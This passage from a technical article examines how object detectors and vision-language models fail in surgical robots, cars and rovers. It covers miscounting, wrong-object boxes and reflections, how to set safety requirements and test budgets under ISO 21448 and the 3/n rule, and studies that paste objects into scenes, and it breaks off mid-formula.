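A surgical robot told to follow the left forceps may follow the right one. Every bounding box and label in its log can still be correct, which makes this failure hard to find.

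Tracking often fails because the detections are ambiguous. Two identical forceps might approach each other along a line, one at pixel 100 moving right and the other at pixel 170 moving left. In the next frame, the detector returns boxes at 130 and 140. If the instruments crossed, the first is at 140. If they touched and drew back, the first is at 130. The boxes are the same in both cases, so a tracker that assumes steady motion will be wrong when the instruments reverse, and one that picks the nearest previous position will be wrong when they cross. A coloured band on one instrument, or a position reading from the robot arm that holds it, would distinguish them.

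A model that chooses an object from a description can make a similar mistake. In *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave six open models about 1,200 phrases, each describing one object in a photograph, and asked for a box around that object. The models had three to eight billion parameters and came from the Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA families. A box with an IoU below 0.5 counted as an error, and one below 0.1 as a box on the wrong object. Wrong-object boxes made up 27.8% to 48.3% of errors, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 176 of 1,200 boxes were wrong and 76 of those were on the wrong object, about 6% of all answers.

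Across the six models, 72.6% of the wrong-object boxes closely fitted some other labelled object, so in most of these errors the model outlined an object accurately but chose the wrong one. The other object could be of any class, so the figure does not measure how often the models confused one copy of an object with another. Some of the errors may also be due to mistakes in the labels. On two other sets of phrases, about a third of the wrong-object errors fell on labels that a later check had found faulty.

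Asking a model the same question again is a weak safeguard against error. Cui and colleagues repeated the question seven times for the four Qwen models, with changes such as a shifted or noisier image. In between 21% and 48% of the errors, the model gave nearly the same box every time. The probability a model assigned to its own coordinates was also a poor guide to whether the box was right, scoring between 0.61 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

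Cui and colleagues had more success with the model's internal state just before it writes the box. They fitted a simple formula to the model's own earlier answers to predict a box from that state, and treated a large gap between the predicted and written boxes as a warning. They then added this gap to an existing error score and sent the most suspicious fifth of the answers for review. The share of wrong-object boxes caught rose from 50.5% to 60.7%, but the share of all errors caught rose only from 51.8% to 52.4%. Adding the gap caught 13 more wrong-object boxes for Qwen2.5-VL-3B but only one more for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

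The method needs access to the model's internals, which many commercial services don't offer. It also adds little when the object is narrower than about 15% of the image, because the predicted box is too imprecise. Small identical items in a row, such as instruments on a tray, are often that narrow.

### The binding problem

To describe an image of a red cube and a blue ball correctly, a system must detect the features red, blue, cube and ball, and keep red with the cube and blue with the ball. If a network records the features but loses the pairing, it cannot tell this image from one of a blue cube and a red ball. The *binding problem* is the difficulty of keeping each object's features together when one network represents several objects at once.

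Two identical chairs share their colour, shape and texture, so only position distinguishes them. If the network represents position imprecisely, it can merge the two chairs into one or attach a description of one to the other. A conventional detector partly avoids this because it gives each candidate box its own scores and coordinates, although features from close neighbours can still mix. A VLM that answers in words has no fixed place in its output for each object.

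*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 paper by Campbell and colleagues that uses the binding problem to explain the limits of VLMs. It also mentions an earlier finding that VLMs count better when objects are further apart. That finding fits the binding explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, that a coarse view of the image merges nearby objects. The binding problem is a plausible cause of failures with copies, but the counting tests below do not separate it from other possible causes.

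### Counting copies

A detector's count is its number of boxes, so a merge lowers the total and a double report raises it. These errors can cancel out. If a detector merges two of ten forceps into one box and reports another twice, the total is still ten. This matters wherever staff rely on a total, as in surgical item counts. VLMs can output a number directly, without boxes that anyone could check. Researchers have tested their counting with plain shapes and with familiar things that have an unfamiliar number of parts.

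#### Plain shapes

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, tested how well eight models count shapes on a white background. The shapes were outlined triangles, squares and circles, all the same size and never overlapping. The models were Qwen2.5 72B, GLM 4.5V, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Ernie 4.5, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Kimi VL A3B and Gemma 3 27B. When an image contained 1 to 20 copies of a single type of shape, the best model, Qwen2.5, gave the exact number 60% of the time. The paper's summary describes single-shape counting as reliable, which seems inconsistent with that figure. But the wrong answers were usually close, and Qwen2.5's counts were off by only 4% on average.

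With three types of shape in the image, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell to 45% and Gemini's fell from 58% to 30%. Guo and colleagues conclude that mixing types caused the drop. But each type could have up to 20 copies, so images with three types held about three times as many shapes on average as images with one, and crowding may partly explain the drop. Giving the shapes random colours improved accuracy for GPT-4o and GLM 4.5V but reduced it for Qwen2.5 and Ernie, so making copies easier to tell apart does not reliably help.

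Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues (2026), in *CountVideoBench*, moved the task to video, which is closer to what a robot sees. Each of their 2,600 synthetic clips shows between 5 and 50 cubes or spheres of one colour while the camera turns. At least one object leaves the view in 83% of the clips, so a model has to count every object without counting any again when it returns. None of the 16 models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the exact number in more than 27.6% of clips. The models saw only ten frames from each five-second clip, and more frames might have helped.

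Every model tended to answer with certain numbers, and its accuracy peaked at those numbers and collapsed at the ones next to them. In GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, this effect was weaker and appeared as local irregularities. A test with trays of exactly 20 items could therefore pass a model that also answers "20" for 19 or 21. Most existing video tests would not reveal this error. Chapus and colleagues surveyed nine and found that the typical correct answer was five or less. A builder should test every count that can occur in use, with the same number of examples for each.

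#### Familiar things with an unusual number of parts

Vo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on altered versions of well-known subjects, such as a puma with five legs and an Adidas logo with four stripes. All five models were right every time on the unaltered subjects, but their accuracy on the altered ones averaged 17.05%. That average includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored about 51%, no better than guessing. The six counting tasks alone averaged about 11%. Across all the tasks, 75.7% of answers matched what a person would expect from the normal version.

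One task is closer to the problem of duplicated objects. The models saw a grid of cells with a pattern of dots or tally marks, and had to count the marks in the one cell that broke the pattern. They were right 22% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers were the number that would have fit the pattern. One defective part in a row of otherwise identical parts might mislead a model in the same way.

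The models seem to receive the information they need but fail to use it. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' image-processing stage, and it identified the number of legs with 95% accuracy. Removing the background also raised the models' average accuracy from 17% to 38%, which suggests that a familiar background prompts them to give the usual answer.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea with newer models and 554 pairs of normal and altered images. The 16 models included GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and recent versions of Gemma and Qwen. Their average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Sonnet 5 was the best model on normal images, at 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. About 77% of the models' errors on altered images gave the normal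 number, and models made this mistake far more often when a part was missing than when there was an extra one. If the same holds for separate objects, a VLM checking a standard tray would be more likely to overlook a missing instrument than an added one.

#### Whether newer models count better

The rise from 17% to about 50% may not reflect progress, because the two studies used different images and questions. The newer test's multiple-choice format explains little of the difference, since the models still scored 46.8% when they had to complete a sentence with the number. Vo and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Grok-4 on their own images and report similarly poor results, so newer models did not automatically do better on the same test.

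Settings may matter more. Guo and colleagues did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, and Alzahrani and colleagues switched it off in most tests. Turning it on for four open models raised accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 points. Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, two models trained specifically to count, averaged 36% on Vo and colleagues' images, about twice the average of the five general models. More capable general models released since these studies may do better, but a builder should test them on the objects in question before assuming so. For a count that affects safety, requiring a box for each object is more sensible, because a person or another sensor can then check where the total came from.

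### Pictures and reflections mistaken for objects

A camera turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat image, so a photograph of a person can produce nearly the same pixels as a person. Size in the image doesn't reliably distinguish them. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object's height in pixels is 1,000 times its real height divided by its distance, so a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall at 17 metres and a picture 0.85 metres tall at 8.5 metres are both 100 pixels high. Without a separate measurement of distance, a detector has to rely on clues such as a frame around the picture or a missing shadow.

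Training may not teach those clues. If annotators draw boxes around people on posters and label them as pedestrians, the detector learns to do the same. If they leave posters unlabelled, the detector gets contradictory examples, because nearly identical pixels count as a person in one place and as background in another. Open-vocabulary models may have a further difficulty, because web captions often call a picture of a dog simply "a dog". Raising the confidence threshold is a poor remedy, because boxes on posters and reflections tend to score high, as in Braun and colleagues' street images.

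Distance sensors help distinguish a poster of a person from a real person. Lidar points from a poster lie on a flat surface, while those from a person stand out from the wall behind. The difference may be too small to measure far away, where only a few points land on each object.

Mirrors are harder because they can cause errors in lidar too. A laser pulse that bounces off a mirror travels on to the real object and returns the same way, so the sensor places a phantom object behind the mirror at a believable distance. Two cameras that measure depth by comparing their views make the same error. The surroundings and the object's movement give better evidence that it is a reflection. The phantom may lie inside a wall on the map, and its movements mirror those of the real object. In an operating room, forceps reflected in a steel retractor would open and close in step with the real pair.

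A machine shouldn't ignore everything that looks like a picture. A life-size cyclist printed on the side of a van is not a cyclist, but the van is still an obstacle, and a real person may be standing in front of an advertisement full of people. The safer design continues to treat the surface as an obstacle and rejects only its classification as a person, once a second source of evidence supports doing so. This check also offers some protection against people who project images to deceive a car, although they can choose the image, place and moment.

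## Setting requirements and working out how much testing they demand

Every detector makes errors, so its builder has to decide which errors matter most and how rare they must be. Both decisions depend on what the machine does after a mistake.

### From harm to a ranked list of errors

A builder can start by listing the objects the machine will meet and working out, for each one, what the machine would do if the detector missed it, misnamed it, merged it with a neighbour or reported it twice. The table shows one invented case per machine.

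| Machine and object | Missed | Misnamed | Merged | Reported twice | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: a pedestrian about to cross | Drives on and hits the person | Takes the person for a post and brakes late | Waits for one pedestrian and pulls away as the other crosses | Waits for someone who isn't there | Missed |
| Clinical robot: forceps on a tray, counted before the surgeon closes the wound | Count too low, so staff search for nothing | A clamp counted as forceps can hide a missing pair | Count too low, so staff search for nothing | Count too high, which can hide a pair left in the patient | Reported twice |
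| Rover: a sharp rock in its path | Drives a wheel onto it | Takes it for sand and drives onto it | Takes a longer route around two rocks | Stops and loses a day waiting for operators | Missed |

Missing an object is the worst error for the car but one of the safer ones for the clinical robot, where missing a pair of forceps causes a delay of a few minutes. A builder who copied the car's requirement for the robot would put most of the effort into preventing missed objects rather than the robot's more dangerous errors.

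Car engineers usually rank hazards by severity, exposure (how often the machine is in a situation where the error could do harm) and controllability (whether a driver or someone else could still prevent the harm). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes these as the components of risk in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic faults. A missed pedestrian ranks high on severity, and in a driverless car nobody aboard can correct the error. For a rover, severity would mean damage to the mission.

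It also helps to work backwards from the machine's behaviour. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) takes an intended action, such as braking for a stationary vehicle, and applies the guide words "no", "less" and "more" to find dangerous deviations. An engineer can then look for recognition errors that would cause each one. For example, the machine could stop braking halfway because a bounding box vanishes for several frames, an error that is not in the table above.

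The list should cover false detections as well as misses, because a requirement that limits only misses would accept a detector that reports objects everywhere. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) identifies both kinds of hazard for an emergency braking system, where the car may be unable to stop before an obstacle or may brake hard for no reason.

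### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a detector that mistakes a deer for a traffic sign may be running exactly as its makers built it. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and covers only road vehicles, but builders of clinical robots and rovers can borrow its method.

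The standard uses the term *triggering condition* for a circumstance that sets off such a failure. In an example from ISO (2022), an emergency braking system on a highway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and it exposes a weakness in the system, its inaccurate perception.

Engineers then sort scenarios into four areas. A scenario spans a period of time, such as the whole approach to a fallen mattress, while a scene is a single snapshot.

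| | Known to the engineers | Unknown to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: a parked car in daylight, which the detector finds | Area 4: an untried kind of cargo that the detector would find |
| Hazardous | Area 2: a mattress that the detector missed in a test | Area 3: an untried kind of cargo that the detector would miss |

Engineers aim to shrink areas 2 and 3. They can shrink area 2 by improving the detector, restricting where the machine operates or handing control to a person. To shrink area 3, they first have to find what is in it. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes the sequence for a simulated robot. When a generated layout makes the navigation software break a safety limit, engineers move that layout from area 3 to area 2, and then to area 1 once they have reduced its risk to an acceptable level. A search that finds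 new hazards therefore makes area 2 grow for a while, and managers shouldn't read that growth as a sign that the machine is getting worse.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the number of scenarios in an area does not measure its risk. One common and deadly scenario can carry more risk than a thousand rare and mild ones. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but provides none for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur.

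For that evaluation, engineers need an *acceptance criterion*, such as at most one accident in a given distance, and a *validation target*, which is a test result that would show they have met the criterion. ISO's example of a validation target is an endurance run of a set length without hazardous behaviour.

### Counting encounters instead of frames

Researchers usually compare detectors by *average precision*. For one class, they lower the confidence threshold step by step, plot precision against recall and take the area under the curve. A perfect detector scores 1. Mean average precision is the mean of these scores over all classes.

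This is a reasonable way to compare general-purpose detectors, but a poor safety requirement. The score combines results from many thresholds, although the machine runs at only one. A distant parked car counts as much as a child ten metres ahead. In a test with 80 classes, if a detector's score for wheelchairs fell from 0.60 to zero, its mean score would fall by less than 0.01. Missing an object that belongs to none of the 80 classes would not lower the score at all.

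Recall at the machine's own threshold is more useful, but it depends on what the tester counts. Suppose a camera takes 30 frames per second and a mattress stays in view for four seconds, giving the test 120 frames but only one mattress. If the mattress's colour causes the detector to miss it in one frame, the detector will probably miss it in the next frame too. A recall of 99% over frames could mean that the detector misses each object in one frame in a hundred, which a tracker can bridge, or that it misses one object in a hundred in every frame.

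A safety requirement should therefore count *encounters*. An encounter starts when an object comes within range and ends when the machine has stopped or passed it. The requirement must also define success. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react and then slows by 6 metres per second every second needs about 23 metres to stop, so a builder might require the detector to box any object taller than 20 centimetres in at least eight of ten consecutive frames before the car is within 30 metres of it. For the clinical robot in the table, one encounter could be one complete count of a tray.

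Encounters can also be correlated. Ten test cars that pass the same mattress on the same afternoon provide little more evidence than one car would.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a detector misses a fraction p of encounters, and each miss is independent of the others. The probability that it gets through n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)^n. To find how many encounters a test needs, set this probability to 5%:

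(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. It also means that n encounters without a miss give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the miss rate. Showing 99.9% recall at 95% confidence, where p must be at most 0.001, therefore takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the equivalent formula for driving distance, which comes from ISO 21448. The formula assumes that failures occur independently and at a constant average rate, but failures in consecutive frames are far from independent. For example, if 3,000 frames without a miss came from 25 mattresses with 120 frames each, the test had only 25 encounters. The upper bound on the miss rate is then about 11%, compared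 with 0.1% if all 3,000 frames were independent.

A confidence level of 95% means that a detector whose true miss rate is at or above the limit would pass no more than one test in 20, so a company that tested 20 such detectors could expect up to one to pass by luck. It does not mean that a detector that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough.

ISO 21448 does not set a confidence level, and Betschinske and colleagues note that the standard's own example uses 67%. At that level, demonstrating 99.9% recall would take about 1,100 encounters, compared with about 4,600 at 99% confidence. A supplier's claim to have validated a recall figure therefore means little without the confidence level.

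A test that allows no misses also fails many good detectors. The table shows the effect of allowing one or two misses while keeping the limit at 0.1% and the confidence at 95%.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 0.05% | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |

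Testers have to choose a row before they start. Betschinske and colleagues warn that extending a test after a miss gives an inadequate system another chance to pass by luck. After a failure, testers must start a new test, and if the failure was serious enough, they must change the system first. Retraining should also restart the count, because the new version may miss objects that the old one found.

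### How low the miss rate must be

The 99.9% figure is only an example. A builder should derive the miss rate from the amount of harm that is acceptable. Betschinske and colleagues describe two calculations that together give:

tolerable miss rate = tolerable harm rate / (encounter rate × chance that a miss causes harm)

Suppose the acceptance criterion allows one serious injury per 100 million kilometres from missed cargo, cars meet cargo in their lane once every 100,000 kilometres, and one miss in ten causes a serious injury. The tolerable miss rate is then 1%, and it takes about 300 encounters to show that the system meets it. Test cars would have to drive 30 million kilometres to meet that much cargo by chance, but engineers could stage the encounters on a track.

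Now suppose a pedestrian steps into the car's path once every 100 kilometres, and half of all misses cause a serious injury. The same criterion allows only two misses per million encounters, and showing this would take 1.5 million encounters. Requirements can therefore need to be much stricter for common objects than for rare ones, even though rare objects are harder to recognise.

A second sensor can help meet such a strict requirement. If a camera and a lidar each missed one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. But heavy rain can impair both at once, so a builder has to check for shared causes of misses before multiplying the two rates.

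The encounter rate and the chance of harm also need evidence. If engineers estimate two factors with 95% confidence each, the confidence in their product may be only 90%. The chance of harm can change with the machine, since more missed detections lead to injuries when a car is faster. If several kinds of error can cause the same injury, their combined rate must stay within the limit.

False detections need their own limit. In an example from ISO 21448, an emergency braking system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Engineers can estimate the average distance between such collisions by dividing the total distance people drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year.

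### The RAND estimate for whole cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing the same for reported injuries would take 3.9 million miles without an injury.

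The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same independent risk, which implies that the software and driving conditions don't change. It also treats the human death rate as known and fixed, although that rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 between 1994 and 2013. Finally, it assumes that the test cars have no fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock therefore call 275 million miles a lower bound. If the cars do have fatal crashes, it would take 8.8 billion miles to estimate their death rate to within 20%, and about 11 billion to have an 80% chance of showing that they are 20% safer than human drivers.

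In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) complains that Kalra and Paddock's report ignores aerospace work on the same problem from almost 25 years earlier. Koopman calls the report dated in the same discussion, and objects to comparing cars that drive in low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones. Koopman and Widen add that a good overall average is not enough if the cars shift risk onto vulnerable people. These objections concern what a mileage figure can prove, and don't make 275 million miles too high an estimate for the question Kalra and Paddock asked.

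Engineers have looked for ways to reduce road testing. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten, including virtual test drives and deliberately difficult routes, and concluded that none could fully replace testing on real roads. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) estimates the probability of dangerous events by searching for them in a simulator. Simulation is cheaper than road testing and can cover far more cases, but *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) points out that it tests only what someone has thought of.

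### Kinds of object that nobody has seen yet

A test without misses says little about kinds of object that never appeared in it. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, shows how often such kinds are likely to turn up. To use it, sort the encounters in a log by kind of object and count the kinds that appear exactly once:

chance that the next object is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / all encounters

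If a log of 10,000 encounters contains 120 kinds that appear only once, the chance that the next encounter will be of a kind not in the log is about 120/10,000, or 1.2%. If we removed one encounter from the log at random, its kind would be missing from the rest only if that kind had appeared once, which is true of 120 of the 10,000 encounters. The next real encounter is in nearly the same position relative to the whole log.

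If 1.2% of encounters involve new kinds of object and the recall requirement allows the detector to miss only 0.1% of all encounters, it can miss at most one in 12 of the new objects, even if it never misses a familiar one.

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) discusses the estimate's statistical bias, but other problems matter more in a log of this size. The estimate depends on how people choose the categories. If they split "box" into cardboard, plastic and wooden boxes, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. The log must also come from the conditions in which the machine will work, since a year in the desert reveals little about objects on snowy roads. People or another sensor have to find the objects, because the detector's own log omits those it misses. The estimate also doesn't measure how dangerous the new kinds are.

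A kind of object that has appeared only once is barely better covered than one that has never appeared, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to conditions with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. If 80 kinds appear exactly twice in the same log, the estimated chance that the next object belongs to a kind seen exactly once is 2 × 80/10,000, or 1.6%. Together with the new kinds, about 2.8% of encounters would involve kinds that the log contains once or never.

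### The heavy-tail argument

Continuing to drive and fixing each failure as it occurs might not work for new kinds of object. Koopman's 2018 slides show why, using two imaginary worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles.

Two hypothetical worlds each produce one surprise every million miles on average. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once every 100 million miles. Each kind appears about ten times during a billion miles of testing, so with luck engineers can fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once every 100 billion miles. The same test reveals only about 1% of them, and fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises only from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

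The second world has a *heavy tail*, meaning that each rare event is very unlikely but there are so many kinds that together they make up much of the risk. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concludes that a car must be robust to new situations and must also detect when it is in one. The purpose of a runtime monitor is to detect such situations.

The Good–Turing estimate, which is the estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind, can help a builder determine which world a machine is in. Both tests would record about 1,000 surprises. In the first world, almost every kind would appear several times, so the estimate would be close to zero. In the second, about 990 kinds would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be about 99%.

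The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that the real world has such a heavy tail, and Koopman put a question mark after the phrase on his slide. The second is that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. Training on a mattress may also help a detector find sofas and rolls of carpet, and a car that brakes for any solid object does not need a separate fix for each. Koopman agrees that generalising from recorded cases will help, but he warns in his recent essay that retraining may not fix even the original problem. He cites a school district's failed attempt to help Waymo, a robotaxi company, train its cars to stop for school buses. How far fixes generalise is probably the most important open question here. A builder can investigate it by testing each fix on related objects left out of the new training data.

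Another reply is that larger fleets will encounter more rare surprises. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so a surprise that occurs once every 100 billion miles happens to them about 30 times a year. Companies that pooled their records would find many more kinds of surprise than any could alone.

A good driving record can also be evidence against a dangerous tail of rare failures, if it is long enough. *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system* (Victor, Kusano and colleagues) reports no injuries in an early million miles without a human driver. But a car that only matched the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles would have about a 46% chance of the same result.

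Koopman argues that developers must catch enough rare cases, though not all of them, to make the remaining risk acceptable. He thinks this is easily a decade away for robotaxis, if it is possible at all. In the meantime, companies use remote assistants, people who help a car from a distance when its software is uncertain. This works only if the car detects that it needs help, the assistant understands the situation and has the time and means to resolve it, and the company keeps the assistant's mistakes rare.

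A human assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a scene, which is far too long when a car is about to hit a mattress. Human help should work better for a rover, which can usually stop and wait for its operators, and for a robot counting forceps, which can ask the nurse beside it. In both cases, the machine must first detect that something is wrong.

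## Testing with rare objects and altered scenes

A test car may drive for months without meeting a mattress or a person on crutches, so a tester needs a faster way to put unusual objects in front of the detector. One way is to search existing recordings for real examples. Another is to edit ordinary images, which is cheap and lets the tester change one thing at a time, although the editing itself can cause errors. A thorough test combines the two:

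1. Collect images of real rare objects from the conditions in which the machine will work.
2. Run the detector on each unaltered image and save its output, including candidates below the confidence threshold.
3. Alter one thing: insert an object, move one, copy one or replace the background.
4. Run the detector again with the same settings and compare the two outputs object by object.
5. Recreate the worst failures with real objects in front of the machine's own camera.

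### Finding real examples

Real examples are scarce even in very large collections. In *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) combined 11 driving datasets into a set of 423,798 images. Annotators searched every image for 90 rare classes, such as wheelchairs, deer and people with crutches. This took more than a minute per image on average, or over 7,000 hours in total.

The training and validation parts contain 344,966 images. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of them (0.07%), and some appear in fewer than 50. If a detector finds the object in all of 50 images, the 3/n rule implies only that its miss rate is probably below 6%, and only if the images show 50 separate encounters. Collections of difficult scenes, such as CODA, can hide this scarcity because their makers choose scenes for the unusual objects in them. Embacher and colleagues found that rare classes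 were often about a tenth as frequent in their own unfiltered images as in CODA.

Search software could replace some of the manual work, but it is not yet good enough to do this well. Embacher and colleagues tested models that rank images by how well they match a description. The best model had a mean average precision of 14.27%, where 100% would mean that every relevant image ranked above every irrelevant one. On average across classes, if 100 test images showed a class, the model's first 100 results would include about 18 of them. Searching with five example pictures instead of a description lowered the best score to 8.31%. Typical errors included returning ambulances in a search for medical staff and dirty windscreens in a search for fog.

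A test set built by searching images with a learned model favours objects that the model recognises easily. If the detector shares the search model's weaknesses, the test will omit the hardest examples. People should therefore inspect some of the images that the search model ranked low.

### Pasting an elephant into a living room

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph and pasted it into another that showed a living room, a method they called *object transplanting*. They moved the elephant around the room and ran a version of Faster R-CNN, one of the strongest detectors of the time, at each position. The detector missed the elephant in many places and called it a chair in one. The elephant also changed the results for objects it did not touch. The detector no longer found a cup and some books, and it relabelled a chair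 as a couch.

The team repeated the experiment with random pairs of photographs and five detectors. For each pair, they copied an object from one photograph along its labelled outline and moved it across the other in ten-pixel steps, which typically produced about a thousand test images. When they pasted a keyboard into a picture of hot dogs, the strongest detector found the keyboard but labelled a partly covered hot dog as both a sandwich and a doughnut.

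The detector may never have seen an elephant in a living room during training, so the odd combination might have caused some of these errors. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore also copied objects to a new place within the same photograph, and errors still occurred. When a copied cow stood near a television, the detector labelled its foot as a remote control. It also mistook the bottom of a partly covered plant for a handbag or a cup when a person's hand was nearby. This experiment is close to the problem of duplicated objects, but it covered only four photographs and one detector, and the team did not count the errors.

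#### How a cat became a zebra

Rosenfeld and colleagues think most of these errors have one root cause, *feature interference*, in which pixels that don't belong to an object affect its classification. The rectangular box around an object can include background and parts of neighbouring objects, and the features inside the box can also draw on pixels from a wider area of the image.

They demonstrated both with a photograph of a partly visible cat that the detector YOLOv3 had labelled as a zebra:

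| Change to the photograph | Label |
|---|---|
| None | Zebra |
| Blank everything outside the box | Zebra |
| Also blank everything inside the box except the cat | Cat |
| Then add random noise outside the box | Dog |

The second and third rows show that other pixels inside the box had caused the detector to label the cat a zebra. The last row shows that pixels outside the box can change the label too. But the experiment used a single photograph, and blanking most of it produces an image unlike any a camera would capture. It shows that interference can happen but doesn't establish that interference causes most errors in ordinary scenes.

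NMS may also spread an error across the image. If the elephant hides an object whose box had been suppressing a second box, the second box can reappear. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that a chain of such changes could reach objects far from the elephant.

#### Measuring how much the output changed

To estimate how often this happens, the team moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. They paired the boxes from before and after the edit, allowing only pairs with the same class name, and calculated a match score:

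score = (sum of the IoUs of the paired boxes) / (the larger of "boxes before" and "boxes after, minus one")

The "minus one" allows for the pasted object's own box. Suppose the detector originally finds a chair, a cup and a book. The table shows four possible results after someone pastes in an elephant.

| Output after the edit | Sum of IoUs | Divisor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant, chair (0.95), cup (0.90), book (0.85) | 2.70 | 3 | 0.90 |
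| Elephant, chair (0.95), book (0.85) | 1.80 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Elephant, couch instead of chair, book (0.85) | 0.85 | 3 | 0.28 |
| No elephant, chair (0.95), cup (0.90), book (0.85), a kite that doesn't exist | 2.70 | 3 | 0.90 |

At a threshold of 0.5, pasting in the object changed the other detections at 20.6% of positions. The figure fell to 4.5% when the team counted only cases in which the pasted object covered none of the original detections. Most of the changes therefore involved some overlap, but the object sometimes changed detections without covering any of them.

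However, the paper's text defines the threshold as the match score below which a position counts as changed, while the table's caption defines it as the smallest IoU at which two boxes match. The vanished cup in the second row would count as a change under the caption's definition but not under the text's, because the score is 0.60. In a street with ten detected objects, losing one pedestrian would lower the score only to about 0.90. The score also misses the imaginary kite in the last row, because the kite fills the place in the formula meant for the elephant. A builder should instead count lost, renamed and extra boxes separately.

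### Whether current detectors have the same weakness

These results face three main objections. Pasting leaves sharp edges that a real scene would not have, so the detector may be reacting to the edit rather than the object. The statistics come from only 29 images, although the team tried many positions in each. The detectors are also from 2018 or earlier.

Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) ran a much larger test in *ContextShift*. They moved, turned, enlarged and shrank objects in COCO photographs, using software to fill the hole each object left. They also replaced backgrounds with plain colours, gradients and noise. The set has 131,885 images, including about 24,000 unaltered copies for comparison. In a separate experiment, they placed each object from 1,079 single-object photographs on 30 natural backgrounds.

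The researchers ran two older detectors (Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR) and three recent ones (D-FINE, RF-DETR and YOLO26). The table shows the change in the number of times the detectors missed the altered object.

| Detector | Object moved within its photograph | Object on new natural backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | +40.7% | +227.1% |
| Deformable DETR | +8.9% | +90.2% |
| D-FINE | +20.7% | +151.5% |
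| RF-DETR | +12.0% | +183.9% |
| YOLO26 | −0.2% | +158.6% |

The paper's summary gives the average change for moved objects as −16.4%, which is outside the reported range of −0.2% to 40.7%. The five values in the appendix average +16.4%, so the minus sign is a mistake.

These are relative increases, so a detector that missed 5 objects in 100 before the edit and 16 after it would have an increase of 220%. The largest increase was for an old design, but the three recent detectors still depended on surroundings, missing about two and a half to three times as many objects on the new backgrounds.

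Lowering the confidence threshold would recover only some of the missed objects, because the detectors mostly proposed no well-placed box for them. On the least suitable backgrounds, the share of objects with such a box, even one with a score of 0.01, fell by 22.5%. Where a box remained, its score fell by only about 3%.

#### Checking against unaltered photographs

If editing caused all the extra misses, objects in unusual surroundings should be no harder to detect in ordinary photographs. To check this, Zlotnikov and colleagues measured how strongly each class of object goes with each type of scene:

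association = log₂ [P(both) / (P(object) × P(scene))] / −log₂ P(both)

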